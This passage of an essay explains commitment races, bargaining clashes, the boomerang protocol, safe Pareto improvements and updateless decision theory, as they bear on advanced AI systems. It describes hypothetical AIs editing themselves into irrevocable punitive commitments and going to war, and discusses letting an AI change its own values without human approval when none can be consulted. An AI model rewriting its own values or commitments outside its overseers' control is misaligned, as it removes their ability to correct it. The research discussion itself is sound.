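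The drivers can show both effects if they get several chances to commit. At each chance, each decides whether to throw out the wheel, and then they look. If exactly one has done it, the other swerves. If neither has, they go on to the next chance, and after the last one they toss the coin. Let *V* be what a driver expects to get if nobody commits at this chance. Waiting is then worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*V*. Setting this equal to 5 − 15*q*, the value of committing, gives *q* = (5 − *V*)/(16 − *V*). One can start with *V* = 3 at the last chance and work backward. In the equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, the results are:

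| Chances to commit | Each commits at the first chance | They crash in the end | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 2.4% | 2.69 |
| 2 | 17.3% | 4.6% | 2.40 |
| 5 | 22.0% | 10.0% | 1.70 |
| 10 | 25.5% | 14.1% | 1.17 |

A driver is more likely to commit at her first chance when there are more chances to come. Waiting is worth less to her because the other driver will have more chances to commit before they reach the coin. As the number of chances grows, the average payoff falls towards 1, which is what a driver gets by swerving every time.

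Kokotajlo considered the objection that any AI system that falls for an argument like "commit now, before the others do" will also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so will be incapable of hurting anyone. He hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it. The table suggests he was right to be cautious, because each driver is making the best choice available given what the other will do, rather than falling for a silly argument.

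### What "first" means

The order that matters is the order in logical time, meaning whose decision depends on whose. The drivers have so far committed in clock time, which Kokotajlo calls only "a helpful metaphor".

Suppose the first driver is a computer program that will run on Friday, and its only instruction is to go straight. The second driver reads the code on Monday and immediately decides to swerve. He has decided four days before the program runs, but his decision depends on what the program does, not the other way around. The program is therefore first in logical time, and it gets 5.

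An agent can learn about another's commitment without reading its code. It can run a copy of the other agent, study similar agents, or think about what sort of agent it is likely to face and how such an agent would reason. If the second driver concludes by thought alone that the program will go straight whatever he does, his best response is to swerve, as if he had seen a steering wheel on the road. On Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at every point a narrow consequentialist submits to the commitments it has learned of so far.

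The agent that has thought less can win this way. Kokotajlo imagines an agent that knows nothing about its rival and commits to a plan that benefits itself, with war as the alternative. If the rival knows enough to foresee this, and is the kind of agent that yields, it goes along with the plan and does worse than if it hadn't known. The ignorant agent is gambling, however, because an equally ignorant rival may have made a similar commitment, in which case they go to war.

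Whether it is better to be earlier or later in logical time depends on the game. In *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, Abram Demski (2018) describes two agents that try to predict each other as competing to be later, and warns that this isn't necessarily wise because in games like Chicken one wants, in a sense, to be earlier. Being later is better in a game where one player wins by guessing the other's number, because the player whose choice is foreseeable always loses. A narrow consequentialist would hurry to commit in Chicken and try to stay unpredictable in the guessing game.

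Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out what happens when one player can simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. They assume that the simulator always best-responds to what it learns, so it yields as a narrow consequentialist would. In one of their examples the payoffs are as follows, with the simulator's written first:

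| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by choosing left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. But if the other player knows that the simulator will look first, it can choose right, and the simulator's best response is then up. The simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the other player's rises from 1 to 2. Kovařík and colleagues found that free simulation adds this second equilibrium, and that if simulating brings the simulator a small bonus, only the second remains. In Chicken, such a bonus leaves only the equilibrium in which the simulator swerves.

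Simulation can also help both sides when a lack of trust keeps them from cooperating. In another of their examples, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI system invest it. If the system is honest, she and the company split a profit of $50,000, and if it isn't, the company takes everything. Without a way to check, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can test the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times out of six and the company is honest 93 per cent of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. So a narrow consequentialist has no general reason to avoid learning about others, though its knowledge hurts it when they can exploit that knowledge to demand more.

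In these examples, only one player can simulate the other. If both try to, it may be unclear who is first. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes a "time loop", in which both agents try to condition their choices on each other's, from cases in which only one can or neither can. If each program begins by running the other in full, neither ever finishes, because every simulation contains another. Demski points out that ordinary game theory also has a loop, since a Nash equilibrium in effect lets each agent come after the other. He leaves open whether logical time can really loop or whether the apparent loop is a flaw in the models.

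Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit early would be greatest in "acausal" bargaining, where agents that may never exchange a message adjust their behaviour to predictions of one another. The others are in effect watching an agent think, so it can't bluff, and what it works out about them may affect how they treat it. He concluded that such agents would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further.

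### Commitments that nobody sees

Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it, and he can choose not to look. One reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that if the second driver wears a blindfold, the first has no reason to throw out her wheel. If both wear blindfolds, both keep their wheels. The reader suggested adding a scanner that beeps if the oncoming car swerves, so that the drivers keep some useful information without becoming vulnerable to each other's commitments.

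Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment. The driver binds himself to act on what he already believes, in the hope that the other driver will see this and adapt. If he believes that she will swerve, he will go straight, and if she knows this, she had better swerve. So the drivers may race to put on blindfolds instead. If both succeed, they are back in the ordinary game of Chicken, in which they can still crash. Whether a driver is better off with a scanner depends on what he expects the other to do. The blindfold does ensure that the other driver gains nothing by removing her steering wheel, provided that she knows about the blindfold in time.

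Some commitments fall in between, because the other side sees them imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. If he is right, agents have much less reason to race, since few will ever be perfectly sure what another has done.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain Bagwell's result and test it with a simple game. A leader and a follower each choose left or right. Right is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower can't see the leader's choice, both choose right, and the leader gets 3.20 German marks. If the follower sees the leader choose left, he chooses left too, and the leader gets 4.80. A visible commitment to left is therefore worth 1.60 marks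 to the leader.

Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If he is certain that she will choose right, he will treat any report of left as a mistake and ignore it. She then gains nothing by choosing left, so she chooses right, as he expected. If he is instead certain that she will choose left, he will choose left whatever the report, so she could switch to right and get 6.40. Both choosing right is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, just as if the follower saw nothing.

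Noise has a less drastic effect in Chicken. If the second driver's view of the first is slightly unreliable, the equilibria without randomising are again those of the ordinary game. In one, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. In the other, the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, because he is so sure she will swerve that he would disbelieve a report that her steering wheel is missing. The first driver can still get the result she wants, but committing no longer guarantees it.

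Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his own example always has such an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In Huck and Müller's game, if the report of the leader's move is wrong one time in a hundred, she chooses left 99 per cent of the time in that equilibrium. Because she sometimes chooses right, the follower has reason to take the report seriously. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to several leaders and followers and found that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes with perfect observation approximately survives small amounts of noise.

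Huck and Müller's experiment supported the critics. They had 120 economics students play for money in three versions of the game, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. Students played five rounds, with a new partner each time. When the reports were wrong 1 per cent of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders committed to left in the first round and 19 did in the last. When the reports were wrong 10 per cent of the time, 7 did in the first round and 14 in the last. With perfect reports, 14 also did in the last round. In a further session with 10 per cent errors and ten rounds, 9 of the 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds.

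The followers mostly acted as if the reports were accurate. In the noisy versions, followers were told 212 times that the leader had chosen left, and they responded with right only 16 times. The leaders learned to rely on this. Only a few marks were at stake, so the experiment is only modest evidence about serious threats. But it does suggest that moving first remains valuable against opponents who treat good evidence of a commitment as certain, even if a perfectly calculating opponent might not treat it that way.

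The effort of observing the leader can undermine commitment as much as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if he could not observe it at all. A follower who is sure what the leader will do gains nothing by checking, and if the follower won't check, the leader has no reason to commit. This matters for logical time because simulating another agent, or thinking carefully about it, takes computation.

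Here too the result depends on the details of the model. Commitment regains its value if the players are somewhat less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the follower can buy a more or less precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. The leader in this model earns more than in the standard contest, where the follower sees everything.

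## What happens when commitments clash, and what could limit the damage

Commitments can clash even when neither side wants to exploit the other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that think about game theory and then edit themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly: one defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution allows. When they meet many years later, each judges the other to be a bully by its own definition, and they end up in all-out war.

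### Two ideas of a fair deal

A bargaining solution is a formal rule that picks one division of the gains from agreement as the fair or reasonable one. Applying it requires knowing which outcomes the parties could agree on and what each gets if they don't agree. For example, the best available outcomes might lie on a line that runs from (0, 50) to (50, 50) and then down to (100, 0), where the first number is the first system's payoff. If talks fail, each system gets 0. The first system can get up to 50 without reducing the second's payoff, but each unit it gains beyond that reduces the second's payoff by one unit.

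The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over failure. On the sloping part of the line, the first system gets some amount *x* of at least 50 and the second gets 100 − *x*. The product *x*(100 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 50, so the Nash solution is (50, 50).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts with the most each side could get, which is 100 for the first system and 50 for the second. It gives each side the same fraction of its maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the fraction is *t*, they get 100*t* and 50*t*, which add up to 100 when *t* is two thirds. So the solution is about (66.7, 33.3).

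Each rule can be defended. Suppose initially that no agreement gives the first system more than 50. Both rules then give (50, 50). If we then add the outcomes in which it gets between 50 and 100, Nash's rule still gives (50, 50), because that outcome is still available and none of the new ones has a higher product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first system more, because the most it could get has doubled.

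Further study might not lead the two systems to agree on a bargaining rule. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* call Nash's solution "perhaps the leading model of bargaining in economics", but models of commitment support more than one rule. Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, outcomes approach a generalised Nash solution, which allows for unequal bargaining power. In Dutta's 2024 model, very high costs of conceding lead instead to Kalai's proportional solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion.

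Suppose the first system has committed to getting 66.7 and the second to getting 50. No available outcome gives both what they insist on, so both get 0. They disagreed about only 16.7. The first could have had 50 by giving way, or the second could have had 33.3 by doing so.

If each had held the other's view of fairness, the first would have asked for 50 and the second for 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. Their demands clash because each holds the view that favours itself. This may not be a coincidence, since a narrow consequentialist choosing which standard of fairness to commit to will pick the one it expects to benefit it most.

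In Kokotajlo's story the systems do worse than 0, because they have also bound themselves to punish. He didn't claim this was the default outcome, but he worried that an AI with good values might get into so many such fights that its makers would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser.

### What bargaining theory proves

Economists have shown that perfectly rational bargainers can end up in this position. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model of Schelling's commitment tactics. In the model, two parties announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then sticks to its demand or concedes. The penalty is either zero or so high that the party is stuck. Crawford showed that talks can fail, and that if the chance of being stuck is small, every equilibrium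 carries some risk of failure.

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reworks the model with slightly different payoffs. Each party independently has probability *q* of being stuck with its commitment. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which talks fail with probability *q*², and when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Dutta finds the same when both parties can see each other's costs before deciding whether to concede.

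Suppose the parties are about to divide a surplus of 1, and one of them would get a share *s*. She considers demanding almost everything instead:

- With probability 1 − *q* she is free to back down, and can still get at least *s* by accepting the other party's offer.
- With probability *q*(1 − *q*) she is stuck and the other party is free, so he concedes and she gets almost 1.
- With probability *q*² both are stuck and she gets nothing.

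Demanding almost everything is therefore worth at least about (1 − *q*)*s* + *q*(1 − *q*), which is more than *s* whenever *s* is below 1 − *q*. At least one party has a share of one half or less, so if *q* is below one half, that party has an incentive to demand almost everything.

Weak commitments thus make some risk of failed talks unavoidable, because a party that overreaches can usually back down. The risk is modest: if *q* is 0.3, talks fail 9 per cent of the time in the equilibrium where both parties overreach. Strong commitments make an equal split possible, but they also make failure much more likely if both parties overreach anyway. If *q* is 0.95, which is closer to what Kokotajlo imagined for software, talks fail 90 per cent of the time when both do so.

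Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a bleaker result by assuming that attempting a commitment slightly lowers a side's payoff and that each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. They rule out strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeat this with the strategies that remain. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes are left. One side takes everything in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict. If attempts sometimes fail, the only outcome left is that both sides try to commit to demanding the whole surplus, and conflict occurs with probability *q*², the chance that both attempts succeed.

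The small cost of committing helps explain why the two sides don't compromise. Suppose each side plans to commit to demanding half. Either side could save the cost by not committing and accepting the half that the other leaves. But if one side isn't going to commit, the other should demand everything. *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the parties can't reach efficient compromises even though the model allows them to make any side payments.

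Dutta also found conditions under which the problem disappears. He let the cost of backing down take any value in a range, and assumed that both parties observe the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand then has a further drawback, because it gives the other party less to gain by conceding and so makes them more likely to hold out. If both face the same uncertain cost, talks never fail in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, talks don't fail as long as high costs are likely enough, and an equal split is an equilibrium.

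Public politics fits this model fairly well. Dutta's example is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, whose demands about an anti-corruption bill were rejected by the government. Nobody knew beforehand which side the public would take. The government backed down after rallies and polls showed that Hazare would disappoint more supporters by giving in than it would. An edit that an AI system can't undo is different, because it binds the system equally firmly whatever the system has demanded. That is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption, so the more hopeful result may not apply to the commitments that worried Kokotajlo.

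It also matters how long commitments last. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both sides commit before each round of offers, but only for that round. The parties then agree immediately. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that last for a random length of time. The parties start with incompatible commitments and wait until one lapses. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual deal. Larger groups can also avoid waste by deciding by majority, if the parties will accept a vote. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains when everyone must agree, but no such equilibrium when a majority is enough.

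People do better than most of these models predict. In an experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum and in theory should have demanded 10 euros, but responders mostly committed to about half. When both could commit at once, commitments clustered even more tightly around half, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached agreement. Pairs who couldn't commit still often failed to agree.

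These people had an obvious standard to share, and they largely settled on equal money. They could instead have split the gains over failure equally, which would have given the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5. The two AI systems have no such obvious standard, because the lopsided set of outcomes makes both of their standards look natural, and they choose between them before they meet.

### Commitments with exceptions

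One remedy is to write exceptions into the commitment. A driver in Chicken could bind herself to go straight unless the other driver has also bound himself to go straight. Suppose that if both drivers make this commitment, they toss a coin as before and each get 3 on average.

The conditional commitment is better than waiting. Against a driver who merely waits, it gets 5, where waiting would get 3. Against an unconditional commitment it gets 1, the same as waiting. But it doesn't remove the reason to commit unconditionally:

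| | Second driver commits conditionally | Second driver commits unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver commits conditionally** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First driver commits unconditionally** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

These are the payoffs of the original game, so the drivers are playing Chicken again, this time over who includes the exception. Each does better to leave it out if the chance that the other leaves it out is below 2/13.

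The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, makes this point in an April 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could promise to drop the demand if it conflicts with the other's. But an AI may reason that a rival that sees this promise will exploit it by demanding more, and so keep its own demand unconditional.

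A softer exception has the same weakness. Suppose the second system in the fairness example promises to meet any other honest standard of fairness halfway. Halfway between (50, 50) and (66.7, 33.3) is about (58.3, 41.7), which is much better for both than war. But if the first system knows about the promise before it chooses its standard, it can adopt one that gives it all 100, which moves the halfway point to (75, 25). To prevent this, the second system has to decide which standards count as honest, and the two can disagree about that too.

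Exceptions also help only with clashes the agent has foreseen, and Kokotajlo thought that even AI systems wiser than people might make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

### The boomerang protocol

The boomerang protocol tries to deal with unanticipated clashes by making every commitment provisional at first. It requires some trusted system for recording commitments, which could be a computer network like Ethereum or a powerful international body. The recording system needs to establish when each party published its commitment. The procedure has four steps:

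1. A party publishes a commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. During the delay, the party decides whether to keep or revoke it, and submits that decision in encrypted form so that nobody else can read it.
3. A party whose delay ends later may make its decision depend on the decision of a party whose delay ends earlier, but not the other way around.
4. After the delay, the parties reveal their decisions and the recording system enforces them.

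Anyone else who learns a party's decision before the delay ends can cancel the commitment. This rule is meant to stop parties from showing each other their decisions early, which would start a new race.

Suppose the first driver publishes the commitment "I go straight" at one second past noon, and the second publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. If they had committed by throwing out their steering wheels, they would now crash. Under the protocol, each has a minute to think. He submits the decision to revoke his commitment if she keeps hers, and she submits the decision to keep hers. Her commitment becomes binding, his lapses, and he swerves.

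If she keeps her commitment, deciding to keep his regardless gets him −10, while the conditional decision gets him 1. If she revokes hers, he gets 5 either way. So the conditional decision is never worse for him, and she can keep her commitment with some confidence. The protocol uses the time of publication to determine who gives way, which ordinary conditional commitments leave open.

Parties still have a strong incentive to be first, since the first driver gets 5 and the second gets 1. But they race only to publish, and a published commitment doesn't bind them until the delay is over. They can use the time to check whether their commitments clash, which may not be obvious when there are many parties. A further rule lets them improve on a hasty result. The second driver may realise that both could stop, and that he could pay the first driver a little to agree. He can then publish that offer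 and let her decision depend on it, even though his offer becomes binding later than her commitment.

The protocol's main weakness is that parties can commit outside its recording system. To prevent this, everyone would have to find it easier or more convincing to commit through the system, or punish those who don't. An agent that can bind itself by editing its own code has little need for such a system. It might also cheat by announcing its decision and hiring a reliable agent to submit it, or build a reputation for never giving way.

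A deeper problem is that the first driver may be able to predict the second driver's decision, despite the encryption, if she can read his code. If he is built to keep every commitment no matter what, and she yields to what she predicts, she will revoke her own. He then comes first in logical time even though he published second. So the protocol could prevent accidents between agents that can't predict each other well, but it does little about the acausal bargaining that worried Kokotajlo most.

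### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the parties' demands as they are and tries to make a clash less destructive. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents carry out their strategies that leave every party at least as well off as the original conflict would have, however it ended. The agents don't have to agree about what is fair.

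Suppose somebody pads the cars in Chicken, so that a crash is worth −1 to each driver and not −10. This sounds like a plain improvement, but much depends on how the drivers respond. With one chance to commit before looking, as in the earlier calculation, the results are:

| | Each driver commits | They crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 15.4% | 2.4% | 2.69 |
| Padding, and the drivers take more risks | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |
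| Padding, and the drivers behave as before | 15.4% | 2.4% | 2.91 |

If the drivers adjust to the padding, they crash ten times as often and are both worse off than without it. The padding is a safe Pareto improvement only in the last row, where they behave as though a crash were still worth −10. It then makes a crash less bad and changes no other outcome.

A safe Pareto improvement of this kind therefore leaves committing early exactly as attractive as before, so it doesn't slow the race down. It does reduce what the parties lose if they both commit early.

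The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways of arranging this. The first is a surrogate goal, something new that an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten that instead. Suppose the farmer makes herself mind the smashing of a certain flowerpot exactly as much as a blocked road, and becomes just as likely to pay to prevent it. The man loses 1 if he has to block the road, but almost nothing if he has to smash the pot, so he threatens the pot and still asks for 6. If she refuses, she loses a flowerpot but can still use her road.

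The second way is a renegotiation program. Each agent bargains as it would have anyway. If that leads to conflict and both agents are running renegotiation programs, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they carry it out if their proposals match. In the Center's example, two agents are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent, and by default one of them would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they still fail to agree and both still try to take over, but neither sets off the device.

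Better fallbacks are possible in theory. According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which agents would each choose a safe Pareto improvement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had conceded completely. In the fairness example, the first system would get 50 by conceding and the second would get 33.3, so they could agree beforehand that if their demands clash, they will get at least (50, 33.3) instead of (0, 0). Raising its demand from 66.7 to 100 would neither help nor hurt the first system in a clash, because its fallback depends on what the second system leaves it, which is still 50. But the second system's fallback would drop from 33.3 to 0.

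### Why agents might not use them, and how they could lose the chance

The drivers in the last row of the table have a reason to cheat by committing more often. A driver who knows about the padding, and expects the other to keep committing 15 per cent of the time, gets about 4.1 by committing and 2.7 by waiting. If each expects the other to cheat, neither will want the padding. The Center compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

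An agent may therefore take part only if it can see that doing so won't lead the other agent to demand more. The Center is considering two versions of this condition. In one, an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other takes part. In the stricter one, they must not depend on whether the agent *expected* the other to take part. The stricter condition is hard to meet because an AI company may train its systems to bargain harder if it expects them to use surrogate goals.

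There are usually many ways to make a clash less destructive, and some suit one party better than another. If (0, 0) can become either (40, 30) or (30, 40), the two systems have something new to bargain over. The 2024 result addresses this, but the Center wants to relax or better understand several of its assumptions, including those about what the agents believe and what each can verify about how the other would have behaved. It is also unclear how well the result holds if one agent moves first.

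The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to leave the matter there. One danger is that an agent will do things in the wrong order, since a surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. The farmer sets sensible terms if she already cares about the flowerpot. But if she decides how stubborn to be before she cares about it, and knows that the man will later threaten it, she has little reason to be careful. An agent that rushes to commit may therefore lose the remedy, though one that waits too long may also lose it by letting others move first.

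Developers could also rule out the remedy by accident. In the agenda's example, a company forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which looks like a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could not adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. It hopes to collect enough cases like this to write a simple checklist for developers, but concedes that a checklist may be of little use if most of the risk comes from commitment races themselves.

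## How updateless agents differ

An updateless agent may refuse to pay the man who blocked the farmer's road even though it cares only about money. The usual explanation uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who never lies and is very good at predicting what people will do tells you that he has tossed a fair coin. It landed heads, so he asks you for 100. If it had landed tails, he would have given you 1,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on heads. Nothing else depends on what you do. In the original version, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the prize is $10,000 on heads, and the request for money comes on tails.

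Once you know that the coin landed heads, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing, so a narrow consequentialist keeps the money. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $450 on average (½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100), and being someone who refuses is worth $0. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have bound yourself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which you owe a third party $1,000 if you don't hand over the $100, much like the bet Schelling recommended to his house buyer. But you hear about the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent still pays, because paying on heads is part of the plan that looked best before the toss.

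### The two rules

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. *U* is the agent's payoff, E is an expected value, and a vertical bar means "given".

- **Updateful agent:** after observing *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest E[*U* | *a*, *o*].
- **Updateless agent:** it finds the policy π with the highest E[*U* | π], calculated from its prior. After observing *o*, it takes the action π(*o*) that this policy assigns.

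Despite its name, an updateless agent responds to what it sees. It can follow the policy "carry an umbrella if it is raining", which requires checking for rain. But it doesn't use the rain to reconsider which policy is best.

The rules differ in two ways, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have bound itself to act. If you compare policies instead of actions but still take it as given that the coin landed heads, the policy of paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so you refuse, just as an updateful agent would.

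The two rules agree in most situations. They agree when the probability of each observation doesn't depend on the policy and the payoff after each observation depends only on the action taken there. The value of a policy is then the sum, over all observations, of *P*(*o*) × E[*U* | π(*o*), *o*]. The agent can maximize this sum by choosing the best action for each observation separately, which is what an updateful agent does. Choosing each action separately doesn't work in counterfactual mugging, because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. It doesn't work with extortion either, because the farmer's chance of finding her road blocked depends on what she would do if it were.

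Judged from the prior, an updateless agent does at least as well as an updateful one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) observe that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one an updateful agent would follow, whereas an updateful agent can't always follow the best policy. But which policy is best depends on the prior. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second stranger, who gives money to people who would refuse the first one. Suppose he gives them 1,000, and you meet him with probability *p* and the mugger with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying is then worth 450(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

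One of those readers objected that once you have met the mugger, you know which stranger you are dealing with, so it seems wrong to keep using the old probabilities. He dropped the objection when he saw that what you would do if you met the mugger can affect what you receive even if you never meet him.

### Extortionists who predict and extortionists who don't

Suppose a share *s* of extortionists threaten everybody, and the rest threaten only people they correctly predict will pay. As before, the farmer can pay 6 or lose 10. If her policy is to pay, every extortionist threatens her, and she loses 6 to each. If her policy is to refuse, only the share *s* threaten her, and she loses 10 to each of those, which averages 10*s* per extortionist. The updateless farmer therefore refuses when *s* is below 0.6.

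A narrow consequentialist pays whenever somebody threatens her, whatever *s* is. If *s* is 0.3, she will lose 60 to ten extortionists. The updateless farmer will lose about 30, because seven of the ten will leave her alone.

When a man threatens the updateless farmer, she can work out that he threatens everybody, since the men who predict would have foreseen her refusal and stayed away. She still refuses, though she knows that refusing hasn't deterred him and will cost her 4 more than paying. She can't simply make an exception for men who would have threatened her anyway, because every threat she received would then fall under it. She would always pay, and the men who predict would start threatening her too. An exception helps only if she can recognise the indiscriminate men by a sign that the others can't copy. She could then pay those men and refuse the rest, at an average cost of 6*s*.

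The updateless farmer may still refuse when the predictions are imperfect. If the men who predict misjudge one in ten of those who would pay and one in ten of those who would refuse, refusing costs 1 + 9*s* on average and paying costs 5.4 + 0.6*s*. The farmer then refuses when *s* is below about 0.52.

A landslide is like extortion with *s* equal to 1. Nothing about the farmer affects whether it happens, so she pays the crew 6 to avoid losing 10. If *s* is 0.9, the updateless farmer also pays an extortionist 6, because refusing would cost her 9 on average. Somebody who objects strongly enough on principle to rewarding extortion would still refuse.

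### Two transparent boxes

The two rules can also recommend different actions where there are no threats. In transparent Newcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem, you face two transparent boxes and may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the second if he predicted that you would take only that box on seeing it full. You see that the second box contains the $1 million.

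A causal agent that sees the million in the second box takes both boxes, because the million is already there and taking both gets it an extra $1,000. An evidential agent also takes both, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in a box it can see into. In the original Newcomb's problem, where the second box is opaque, the evidential agent takes only that box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is inside. An updateless agent takes only the second box even when it can see the million.

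Giving up the $1,000 when the second box is full earns more on average, because agents that do this usually find the box full. They take the $1,000 when the box is empty, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Agents that always take both boxes usually find the second one empty and average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues note that causal and evidential agents would both accept an offer to bind themselves to the first policy if it came early enough.

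The problem makes sense only if the predictor considers what you would do on seeing a full box. If he tried to predict what you will actually do, a contrary person could prove him wrong every time by taking both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty. Likewise, the extortionists have to predict what the farmer would do if they threatened her, and that question has an answer even if they never threaten her.

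The table adds a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| Agent | Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Extortion, with *s* below 0.6 | Transparent Newcomb, with the box full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Keeps the 100 | Pays | Takes both | Defects |
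| Evidential | Keeps the 100 | Pays | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | Pays the 100 | Refuses | Takes one | Defects |
| Updateless evidential | Pays the 100 | Refuses | Takes one | Cooperates |

The last column shows that whether an agent updates is a separate question from whether it reasons causally or evidentially. Neither program observes anything before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues also discuss functional decision theory, which is updateless and treats identical programs as a single procedure whose output the agent controls. In all four problems, an agent that follows this theory behaves like the one in the bottom row.

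### Is an updateless agent a consequentialist?

An updateless agent isn't a consequentialist by Kokotajlo's definition. When the coin lands heads, it pays 100 and expects nothing in return, so it doesn't take the option with the highest expected payoff after every history. It also violates the other condition in the earlier reconstruction, because the updateless farmer pays after a landslide but refuses the extortionist.

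Yet she chooses her policy only by its expected consequences. The man's malice doesn't matter to her in itself. She cares that he predicts her behavior to decide whether to block the road, and she would treat a kind man the same way if he did that too. So an updateless agent is a consequentialist about policies but not about individual actions. Ethics has a similar distinction between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its effects, and rule utilitarians, who judge general rules by their effects.

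*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two sorts of problem by who benefits from the policy. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent, and an agent that has seen heads no longer believes those versions exist. The farmer who refuses a man who threatens everybody is in much the same position, because she loses 10 today under a policy that benefits her in situations she isn't in.

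In the other sort of problem, the agent making the choice gets the benefit itself. An example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box is opaque and the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If the agent does the calculation and treats the prediction as settled, it will take both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the second box empty. An agent that chooses as though it hadn't yet done the calculation takes only the second box and gets the million. So even someone who thinks it foolish to pay to benefit versions of oneself that don't exist can have a reason to choose updatelessly in some cases.

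### Why a narrow consequentialist would change itself

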